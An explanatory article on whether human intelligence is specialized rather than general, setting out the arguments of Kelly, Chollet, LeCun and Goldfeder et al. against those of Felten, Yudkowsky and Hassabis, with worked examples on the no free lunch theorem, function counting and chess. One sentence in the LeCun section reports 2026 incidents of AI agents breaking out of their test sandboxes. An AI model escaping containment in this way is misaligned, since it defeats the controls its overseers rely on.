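# Is human intelligence specialized rather than general?

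## The claim, its three meanings and the people who make it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of domains, including unfamiliar ones. It comes in degrees. Psychologists and philosophers of mind have long disputed whether people have it or have only a set of abilities that evolution tuned for human life. Since about 2017, several prominent technologists have also used the view that human intelligence is specialized in arguments about artificial intelligence, to cast doubt on superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

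In its simplest form the argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is specialized. People do well at the tasks that mattered to their ancestors and badly at most others.
2. Humans were the supposed example of general intelligence, so there is no such thing as general intelligence.
3. Nobody can scale up a thing that does not exist, so nobody will build a machine with a superhuman amount of it.

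The conclusion matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI and capability grows very fast. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, an extract from an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, opens with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 description of this loop. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. A machine that excelled only at chess would not start this loop. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom making the same distinction. He says that bats, calculators and chess programs already beat people in narrow domains, but that the deeper issues arise only with machines whose intelligence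 is general.

### Three claims in one

"Human intelligence is specialized" can mean at least three things, and the people who use the argument do not all mean the same one.

- Humans are not universal. Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every computable environment, that is, in every setting that a computer program could in principle generate. No finite system has it. Chollet and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both make this claim about people.
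- The human mind is made of special-purpose parts. On this view people have many separate abilities, each for its own kind of problem, and no general faculty behind them. The writer Kevin Kelly leans this way, and so does a 2026 paper of which LeCun is a co-author. Chollet rejects the view in its strong form.
- No single scale ranks ability. If intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than" may have no clear meaning. This is Kelly's main claim.

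A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A mind with a single all-purpose learning mechanism and a small memory would fall far short of universality but have no special-purpose parts. A mind with many special-purpose parts might combine them to solve problems that none of them evolved to solve. And two minds can differ along twenty dimensions with one ahead on all of them.

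Being specialized therefore does not necessarily rule out general intelligence. Humans almost certainly cannot solve every possible problem, but general intelligence in the ordinary sense only requires solving a wide range of them. The claim that the mind is made of special-purpose parts would be a stronger objection if it were true and the parts could not work together on new problems. Experiments are needed to test both conditions.

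### Kelly's case against a single ladder

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published an essay on the "myth of a superhuman AI" in 2017. The computer scientist Edward Felten summarized and answered it in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kelly listed five beliefs that he considered myths and set a "heresy" against each. Three of the heresies concern the cost of copying human thought in other materials, the limits to how far intelligence can grow, and what progress requires besides intelligence. The other two are about intelligence itself. One is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. The other is that humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs.

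Kelly supports the point about dimensions by comparing animals, in a passage reproduced in an approving commentary in The New Atlantis. He reasons that if intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank animals as different as squirrels, parrots, octopuses and gorillas from least to most intelligent, but nobody has evidence of such an order. He adds that we also have no measure that would show all these animals to have the same amount of general intelligence, only many measures of many kinds of cognition. The commentary adds that dogs read human tone of voice, expression and posture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools and dogs do not, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three is the most intelligent.

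The argument depends on the lack of a measurement, so finding one would undermine it. It also concerns differences between species and reveals little about how any one species solves an unfamiliar problem. Kelly's other heresy, about general-purpose minds, is less clear. It might mean only that people cannot solve every problem, but his description of intelligence as a complex of many "types and modes of cognition" suggests the stronger view that the mind is made of special-purpose parts.

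In his reply, Felten accepts, for the sake of argument, that intelligence has many dimensions. Playing center field in baseball also takes several skills, among them running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is still far better at the job than Felten, because each beats him at every component skill. Scores on several skills give a partial order, in which a player who is ahead on every score is better, whatever weight each skill gets, but two players can't be ranked if each beats the other at something. Having many dimensions therefore doesn't make "smarter than humans" meaningless, though Kelly is right that it rules out a complete ranking of all minds. Felten expects that machines, if their abilities stay separate, will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

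A reader's comment under Felten's post raises a reasonable objection to the analogy. We know fairly well which skills make a center fielder, and we can measure them. It is less clear that anyone has a list of the component skills of intelligence. Without one, it is hard to say when a machine is ahead on all of them.

### Chollet and the octopus

Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras, published his essay against the intelligence explosion later in 2017. His own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins by stating that intelligence is situational and that there is no general intelligence. He argues that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, so a better brain alone would not set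 off an explosion.

Chollet gives two reasons for denying general intelligence. The first is the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that all learners do equally well on average across every possible problem, with each problem counted equally. The second is that all known intelligent systems are, he says, highly specialized. A Go program is specialized in playing Go, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. The brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and it needs these expectations to take control of a body at all.

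The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He agrees that humans are not absolutely general, since human reasoning would stop working in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. But he argues that humans solve a much broader problem than octopuses do, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. The Moon has no air and humans did not evolve there, but it is similar enough to Earth at a deep level that learning from experience still works.

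Yudkowsky considers it an open empirical question whether a transplanted brain's motor cortex, the part that controls movement, could learn to control eight arms. It may be too narrow, or it may only start out with strong expectations and need a lot of practice. Either way, he thinks the transplant tests the wrong ability. People learning to steer a strange octopus-like robot from a console, by contrast, would use their whole capacity for deliberate learning, as they do when they learn to drive a car or fly an airplane.

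Any ability, narrow or broad, can be described as "specialized in being its owner". The problem of being human now includes flying airplanes and doing algebra, so the phrase does not establish how broad human intelligence is.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Two years later, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) set out a more careful position that separates intelligence from skill. A developer can give a program almost any level of skill at a known task, by writing in the solution or supplying unlimited training data, without making it better at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some scope of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it had met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same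 practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

The formal version distinguishes the intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. During training, the system generates a skill program to respond to a task's situations, then uses feedback on the responses to generate a better one. The last program must then respond to new situations without further help. For example, a method for training game-playing networks would be the intelligent system, and the finished network for one game would be the skill program.

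Chollet also ranks systems by how far they can generalize, meaning how well they handle situations unlike those they have met.

| Degree of generalization | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases with no novelty or uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that checks every position |
| Local | New cases of a known task, given plenty of examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new pictures |
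| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

Chollet places universality above these. It would cover any task that could practically arise in our universe, and humans do not reach it. They show extreme generalization within the range of human experience, and he calls this "general" only "in a limited sense".

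He compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, yet people can climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. They would still die at once on the surface of Venus. Human thought has similar limits. People can find close to the shortest route between a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

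These examples support the claim that humans are not universal, but Chollet rejects the view that the mind is made of special-purpose parts. He also rejects the opposite view, that it is a blank slate that can learn anything from experience. People have innate assumptions about objects, agents, number and space, and he thinks these let them learn quickly, since no learner can make progress without some assumptions. Machines might generalize better than people or over a wider scope, and he says that such machines would have intelligence beyond ours.

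In a 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that even the most advanced AI arguably fell short of broad generalization. The paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that test how well a system learns new tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third benchmark in the series in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

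LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. In a 2019 interview on the AI Podcast (*Yann LeCun*), he said he disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because human intelligence is "very, very specialized". He supported this with a thought experiment about scrambling the fibers of the optic nerve and a count of how few of the possible visual patterns a brain could learn to recognize. The interviewer objected that people learn in many domains and combine the knowledge. LeCun answered that we seem general to ourselves because we cannot imagine tasks beyond our comprehension.

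LeCun illustrated this with a container of gas. We describe the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which is a tiny amount of information compared with the position and momentum of every molecule. We use the word "heat" for the energy in the motion this description leaves out. LeCun suggested that the molecules' motion could have strong structure that we are not wired to perceive. The example shows how people could overlook their own limits, but it is weaker evidence about how much they can learn, since physicists worked out that gases consist of molecules without being able to see them move.

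LeCun repeated the point for years. In a lecture at Columbia, he called humans "highly specialized" and proposed the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead of AGI (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He gave the same reason in a Paris talk, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

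LeCun accepts that humans are specialized, but he rejects the conclusion that others draw from this about superintelligence, and he does not expect machines to stay below the human level. At Columbia he said that human-level machine intelligence was possible. He went further in slides from a talk at MIT, reproduced in the Alignment Forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, which predict that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. According to the post, most people would call that AGI. One commenter thinks the reasonable version of LeCun's complaint is purely about terminology.

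### The exchange with Hassabis

The disagreement became a public quarrel in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts LeCun's claim on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that our sense of being general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning, but maintained that brains are still "extremely general" and can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed to what people have built, from science to the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

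LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to calling human-level intelligence "general". He was partly right, since both men accept that humans can learn a great deal but cannot do everything. But by Hassabis's standard, a general system could learn anything computable, given unlimited resources. That is more than the ability to cope with a wide range of unfamiliar problems, which people could have even if Hassabis were wrong about what brains can do in principle.

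### The 2026 paper

LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They state that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". They reject two reasons for thinking otherwise as circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then treats humans as the model of it.

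One view is that an ordinary educated adult is general because they can do so many things, such as planning, moving about, reasoning abstractly and understanding what they see. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the same adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. This reply changes the subject from the range of a person's abilities to their level. Someone who does a thousand different things passably has as wide a range as someone who does them all superbly.

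According to the other, human intelligence is general because people can train for any task, whether medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics. The authors are more sympathetic to this view because they also think that adaptation is what matters. But they hold that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, and their main example is that computers easily beat the best human chess players. Chollet's paper makes this position harder to defend, because it lists piano-playing and linear algebra among the things people can do although their evolution never required them. If the evolved range includes linear algebra, calling it specialized tells us little about its limits.

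The authors reply to Hassabis that they have not confused the two terms. They say humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn any computable task, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention. They also object to Chollet's phrase about being general in a limited sense as a contradiction in terms. Yet they describe humans as able to do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is nearly what general intelligence means when generality is a matter of degree.

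The paper makes a claim about how the mind is built, not only about vocabulary, when it describes human intelligence as "a collection of specialized capabilities". The limits of human memory or chess skill cannot establish that claim. Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the charge that they are arguing over a word by saying that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. They propose a different goal, which is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

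LeCun is not alarmed about such machines for other reasons. On the December 2025 podcast he said that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate. By October 2026 he was running a new company, AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed that year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments on badly designed sandboxes, the closed systems meant to contain them.

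## Mathematical arguments from no free lunch and from counting functions

Critics make two mathematical arguments that humans are not universal. One uses the no free lunch theorem, and the other compares the number of possible tasks with the number that a brain could store. Apart from one slip in an interview, the mathematics is sound, but it is less relevant to human abilities than the critics suggest.

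### The no free lunch theorem

The no free lunch theorem most relevant here is about supervised learning, in which a learner sees examples with the right answers attached and must then answer for new examples. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner gets an average of exactly 50% of the new examples right on yes-or-no questions if all possible problems count equally. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar result for methods that search for the best of many options. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) explain these results in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, and argue against the lesson people usually draw from them.

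A lamp with two switches illustrates the theorem. Each switch can be up or down, so there are four settings. The lamp is either on or off at each setting, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways it could work. A learner tries three of the settings, and the lamp stays off each time.

| Left switch | Right switch | What the learner sees | If the lamp needs both switches up | If the lamp is dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
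| Down | Down | Off | Off | Off |
| Down | Up | Off | Off | Off |
| Up | Down | Off | Off | Off |
| Up | Up | Not yet tried | On | Off |

Only two of the 16 possible lamps still fit, and they disagree about the last setting. Whether a learner guesses "on" or "off", it is right for one lamp and wrong for the other. The same is true for any other results from the three trials. There are eight possible sets of results, so every learner is right for exactly 8 of the 16 lamps, however it guesses.

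The same thing happens in larger problems, and more data does not help. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence that begins with one million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next digit is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

Even a learner with unlimited time and memory would average 50%. A human, an octopus, a coin toss and a learner that always expects the future to be the opposite of the past would all get that same average, so the theorem can't be evidence that humans are more specialized than anything else.

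### How critics of general intelligence use it

Chollet writes in the 2017 essay that we know "for a fact" that there is no general intelligence, because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that we can understand an intelligence only in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky quotes this passage in his reply for MIRI.

LeCun makes a similar argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. He says there can never be "a completely general intelligence", because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

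The neuroscientist Blake Richards, who agrees with LeCun, was more careful in an interview. He said the theorem rules out AGI if the term means a system that is good at literally anything. But he added that "all possible tasks" includes bizarre ones nobody would want a machine to do, and that no proof rules out a system that is good at everything we do want. He doubted on practical grounds that a single system would ever manage this. Although networks transfer what they have learned to related tasks very well, he said, nobody had convincingly shown that they could transfer it to arbitrary tasks. He also counted humans as proof that a human level of generality is possible.

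Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, and later to recommend specialist AI. They restate it in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it at those. This is a separate argument, since the theorem does not involve energy. It also assumes that every task needs its own share, but someone who has learned to read does not have to learn again for each new book. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure.

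### Why equal weights matter

The main reply to all these uses of the theorem is that it counts every problem equally, while the real world produces some kinds of problem far more often than others. The lamp example gave equal weight to the dead lamp and the working lamp. People know from experience that most lamps work, which makes "on" the better guess. This knowledge is an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that leads a learner to prefer some explanations of its data to others.

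The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the theorem trivial and considers it a bad sign when someone cites it to make a useful claim about the limits of AI. Chollet later accepted the main point, noting in his 2019 paper that the theorem's uniform distribution over problems does not describe our universe.

In a textbook version of the theorem that doesn't use averages, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. Goldblum and colleagues answer that such a failure matters only if the learner ever encounters the task.

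The no free lunch theorem shows that no learner can succeed without assumptions. The disagreement is about how strong those assumptions have to be. Chollet's 2017 essay treats any learner that makes assumptions as a specialist, but a learner can learn a great deal with very weak ones.

### Yudkowsky's ordering of predictors

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a series of coin flips. Before each flip, a predictor must state the probability of heads. He describes four predictors, from the narrowest to the most general.

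The narrowest predictor always gives a 73% chance of heads. No predictor can do better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but this one never improves if the coin behaves differently.

Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips. It assumes only that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and that this chance could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

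(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before the first flip, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to the right answer within a couple of hundred flips, and it can do the same for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

A person can also notice the order of the flips. Suppose the coin lands heads, tails, tails, and then repeats this three more times. That makes four heads and eight tails, so Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 5/14, or about 36%. As the series continues, the rule's estimate approaches one third, but a person soon becomes nearly certain of each flip in advance.

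Solomonoff induction is the most general of the four. It includes every computer program that could have produced the series and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It can learn any pattern that a short program generates, but it is an ideal that no computer can carry out exactly.

The table shows the chance of heads each predictor would arrive at after a long series. Its last row adds a case where a person also fails.

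| Source of the flips | Fixed guess | Laplace's rule | A person | Solomonoff induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | About 73% | About 73% | About 73% |
| A coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 73% | About 7% | About 7% | About 7% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated, with heads due next | 73% | About 33% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| A short program whose output looks random, with heads due next | 73% | About 50% | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

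If the flips are completely random, the best prediction is always 50%, and a predictor that looks for patterns will do worse than one that doesn't, but only slightly. With a fair coin, Laplace's rule soon settles close to 50%.

The example shows that one learner can be more general than another in a world with some structure, but it doesn't measure how general people are. The ordering is informal, and ranking people above Laplace's rule is rather loose, since someone who guesses by feel may well do worse than the rule with an ordinary biased coin. But a person can learn Laplace's rule and can also spot repeating patterns, which the rule can't detect.

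Yudkowsky also uses the coins to make his point about the octopus transplant more precise. The motor cortex could be like the fixed guess, which always answers 73%, or like a Laplace predictor that starts out as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. The predictor also answers 73% at first, but if the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, its answer falls to about 13% after 1,000 flips and below 8% after 10,000. Both would look equally specialized at birth, so evidence that a brain has inborn expectations does not show whether it can learn something else, which has to be tested separately.

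### Tests on real data

Yudkowsky assumes that the world is full of simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues tested this. They measured the simplicity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million 1s in a row have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. But almost all strings of bits can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. For a random string, the chance that a program at least 21 bits shorter can produce it is at most about one in a million, and 21 bits is less than three letters of ordinary text.

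Real data is much easier to compress than random data. The researchers compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with standard software. When they shuffled the data first, it took up 837 megabytes, which means much of its structure was in the order. If the reviews had been random, the chance of compressing them that far would have been less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

The theorem, however, concerns the answers to a problem, so the researchers also tested whether the answers follow simple patterns. They used trained neural networks to predict the answers. A network that predicts well needs only a short list of corrections to reproduce all the answers. If the network and the corrections together take less space to store than the answers, the answers aren't random. This was true for most of the tables of data they tried and for two standard sets of labeled pictures.

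A learner that prefers simple explanations should then do well in many domains, including ones that its designers never considered. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which engineers developed for images and which assume that neighboring pixels are related. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighboring pixels in these images had no special connection, but the networks still learned to make good predictions. The simplicity of the trained networks was enough to explain most of their accuracy on new cases.

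A network designed for vision learned about flight delays, so a specialized design doesn't necessarily limit a learner to a narrow range of subjects. Experiments on networks can't settle whether a human brain designed for life on the savanna is similarly flexible.

The researchers also looked for a preference for simplicity in language models. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities the longer their shortest formula was. Even untrained models had a preference for simplicity, though it was tiny. Random sequences of 100 symbols had an average complexity of 98.36 on the researchers' scale, compared with about 98.00 for sequences from untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, and between 46 and 61 for those from trained versions. The researchers generated 100,000 sequences of each kind, so the small difference is almost certainly real. Still,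 nearly all of the preference in these models came from training on text.

Many engineers take the no free lunch theorem as a reason for an expert to choose a suitable method for each new problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the expert and the methods together make up one learner, and that a program can do the expert's part. For example, a program could try 100 million methods on 20,000 test cases and keep the most accurate one. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, that method's accuracy on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the test cases.

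In another experiment, they combined two image networks with different strengths. GoogLeNet scored 93.8% on a small set of pictures, while a larger network called ViT scored 72.0%. On a much bigger set, ViT was ahead by 81.1% to 69.8%. The researchers then mixed the two networks' outputs, preferring GoogLeNet wherever it fitted the data. The mixture scored 93.9% on the small set and 81.1% on the big one, though on a third set it scored 72.0%, slightly worse than GoogLeNet's 75.2%. Even so, the two specialized networks together did well on a wider range of data than either did alone, which is a reason to doubt that a mind made of special-purpose parts must be narrow.

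Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world data is like, and they regard several of their experiments as proofs of concept. People also assembled these data sets because they expected to find something in them, so a problem that makes no sense to anybody is unlikely to be included. This selection effect is a point in LeCun's favor. The results answer the argument from the no free lunch theorem well, but they can't rule out that the world contains a lot of structure that people miss.

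### Counting functions

LeCun's other mathematical argument is based on counting functions rather than on averages. In the 2019 AI Podcast interview, just after the thought experiment about scrambling the optic nerve, he asked how many visual tasks there could be. About a million nerve fibers leave each eye. If each fiber is either active or inactive at any moment, recognizing a cat means computing a function that takes a million bits and gives a yes or a no. LeCun argued that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of all such functions, and that people are therefore "ridiculously specialized".

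The same count works on a smaller scale for the lamp. Two switches have 2^2 = 4 settings, which allow 2^4 = 16 functions. Three switches have 8 settings, which allow 2^8 = 256 functions. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and the number of functions, 2^1,024, has 309 digits. A million fibers have 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, so they allow 2^(2^1,000,000) functions.

In the interview, LeCun gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is only the number of patterns. He gave the correct number, 2^(2^1,000,000), in a reply to Hassabis on X in December 2025, and added an upper limit on how many functions brains can compute. He assumed 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with 32 bits to describe each one. That makes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways to set up a brain, and brains can compute at most that many functions. This limit is a vanishingly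 small fraction of 2^(2^1,000,000), whose exponent alone has 301,030 digits. But it is far above 2^1,000,000, so the argument would have failed with the number from the interview.

Even if LeCun's estimate for the brain were a trillion times too low, the fraction would still be practically zero. The conclusion also holds with far fewer than a million fibers. A brain needs one bit for every input pattern to store an arbitrary function, and 52 fibers have about 4.5 × 10^15 patterns, which is more than the number of bits in LeCun's estimate. So a human brain with an eye of only 52 black-and-white pixels would still be unable to learn most of the possible functions of those pixels.

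The same limit applies to every physically possible computer. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, and a computer that stored one bit on each of them could not hold an arbitrary function of 266 inputs, let alone a million. By this standard, any superintelligence would be ridiculously specialized too. LeCun's count shows that people are not universal, but not whether they are more or less general than an octopus or a future machine.

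Nearly all of the missing functions are random tables, in which two pictures that differ by a single pixel have unrelated answers. These functions have no rule to discover, so the only way to learn one is to memorize the answer for every picture. It is hard to see why being unable to do this should make a mind less general.

LeCun knows that most of the functions are random. He responds, in the conversation with Manyika, that any measure of complexity will count a tiny number of things as simple and almost everything else as random. What seems simple to us depends on our own notion of simplicity, so we might mistake real structure for noise, as in his example of the gas.

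Yudkowsky mentions a partial answer to this in passing. Simplicity is not just a matter of taste, because the choice of programming language makes only a limited difference to Solomonoff induction. A program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so a long pattern that is very simple in one language can't be extremely complex in the other.

But people are not ideal learners, so LeCun has a point. A short program can generate the digits of pi, yet hardly anyone who saw a thousand digits from the middle would work out the rule. His count would be fairer if it measured how many of the simple functions people can learn. The hard part is finding the right program in a reasonable time, not storing it, since a program of a thousand bits would take up a negligible part of a brain.

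### Turing machines and limited time

Hassabis's reply to LeCun sets aside the limits on time and memory. It relies on the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that follows a fixed table of rules as it reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines can run any program that any computer can run. The Decoder reports that Hassabis regards human brains and AI foundation models (large networks with very broad training) as approximate Turing machines, so he thinks they can in principle learn anything computable.

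Part of this is well supported. A person with enough paper, pencils and patience can carry out any program by hand, one step at a time, so the brain's design doesn't put any computable task out of reach. That includes every function in LeCun's count, because each is a finite table in which a person could look up the answers. But nearly all of these tables would be too large to fit in the universe.

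However, following a program is much easier than discovering one. With unlimited storage, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, but it would not learn to recognize cats unless somebody gave it a learning program. The ability to run any program is therefore not enough for general intelligence. Hassabis's examples from science and engineering are better evidence, because people had to discover how to do those things.

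Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. They also think it would make little difference if brains were, because the limits of real brains would still restrict people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". For random functions, this repeats LeCun's counting argument. But limited time also rules out many problems that are easy to describe.

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun gives the example of the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. The idea was that a machine could solve any problem by searching through possible solutions, as long as it could check whether a solution was good. But the search often takes far too long. The traveling salesman problem, for instance, is to find the shortest round trip through a group of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, and a computer that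 checked a billion of them every second would need almost two years. With 25 cities it would need nearly ten million years.

Cleverer methods do much better, but no known method is fast for every large group of cities. Machines face the same difficulty as people. A computer a million times faster that still checked every trip could handle only 24 cities in those two years, instead of 20. In practice, people and computers both look for routes that are good enough, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that planning is often possible even though the worst cases are hopeless.

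Their rejoinder therefore shows that people are not universal in practice, even if they might be with unlimited time and paper, but not that the range of things a person can learn in a lifetime is narrow. A tiny fraction of all possible problems could still include almost every problem anyone will ever have a reason to solve.

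## Chess, Moravec's paradox and other comparisons with machines

The mathematical arguments do not establish how wide the range of human abilities is. Critics of general intelligence argue that it is narrow by comparing people with machines. They often cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, have been harder for machines than tasks people find hard, such as chess.

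### Moravec's explanation

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a critical essay, quotes this passage along with his evolutionary explanation, which has four steps:

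1. The parts of the brain that control the senses and movement are very old. They contain what Moravec called a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it.
2. These parts work mostly outside awareness. A person who catches a ball does not notice the work of tracking it, so catching feels easy.
3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which is one ten-thousandth of that time. Evolution has had little chance to improve it, so people reason slowly and with effort.
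4. The effort people feel is therefore a poor measure of how difficult a task really is. Moravec considered reasoning "not all that intrinsically difficult", which is why machines could do it before they could see or walk well.

Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it works only because older, unconscious knowledge supports it.

### From uneven abilities to an "illusion"

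Goldfeder and colleagues write that Moravec's paradox "clearly illustrates the illusion of our generality". They argue that evolution made people good at whatever survival in the physical world required, so what comes most naturally to us is what was most important, not what is simplest. They seem to assume that a truly general mind would find simple tasks easy and complicated tasks hard.

LeCun also used the paradox on the December 2025 podcast that started his quarrel with Hassabis. According to The Decoder, he said that people think of physics and calculus as uniquely intellectual, but computers mastered them decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

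The paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven, but an uneven range of abilities can still be a wide one.

It is also hard to tell which of two systems is unusual by comparing them. A reader's comment under the AI as Normal Technology essay suggests that computers do so well in formal subjects because people invented formal systems by removing the noise from reality and writing down general rules, and then built computers on the same principles. Calculus exercises may therefore be easy for computers because mathematicians had already done the difficult part, not because calculus is simple.

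### Chess and limited memory

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example of the limits to human adaptation. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest player of all time, is good at the game only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer very difficult.

On the podcast, LeCun put it more bluntly ("we suck") and blamed a lack of speed and memory. A simple chess program searches a tree of every move it could make, every reply to each move, and so on. LeCun mentioned breadth-first search, in which the program covers all the possibilities at one depth before it goes deeper, and has to keep them in memory.

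The number of possible move sequences in chess grows very quickly. If every position allows 30 moves, there are 900 ways for each player to move once, 810,000 ways for each to move twice and 729 million ways for each to move three times. A computer that checks ten million positions a second would check all 729 million in 73 seconds, while a person checking one a second, day and night, would need 23 years.

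That person would understand the task and use a correct method, but would be far too slow. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, which Chollet includes among the things people are bad at, is a similar case. Hardly anyone can do it mentally, because it takes too much working memory. On paper it takes 100 small multiplications and some addition, which most people can learn as children. Failures like these are evidence of limited resources and don't show that a general ability is missing.

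Limits on time and memory still matter. Nobody can play chess if each move takes 23 years, and many subjects would be beyond a mind with much less memory than ours. Chess shows that a machine can greatly exceed people at something they have practised for centuries, but it shows much less about how many different things people can learn.

Hassabis replied that it was amazing that humans could have invented chess at all. Carlsen may not play perfectly, he wrote, since he has finite memory and limited time to choose a move, but what he can do is still incredible. The invention of chess is not especially strong evidence of general intelligence on its own, because people designed the game for other people to enjoy and would hardly have kept one that nobody could play. It is more impressive that people worked out how to build machines that search game trees well, despite being bad at it themselves.

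Chollet makes a better argument from chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, and humans did not evolve a talent specifically for it, so a person who plays well must have used abilities that could also have produced many other skills. We can't assume this about a program, which may owe its skill to the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

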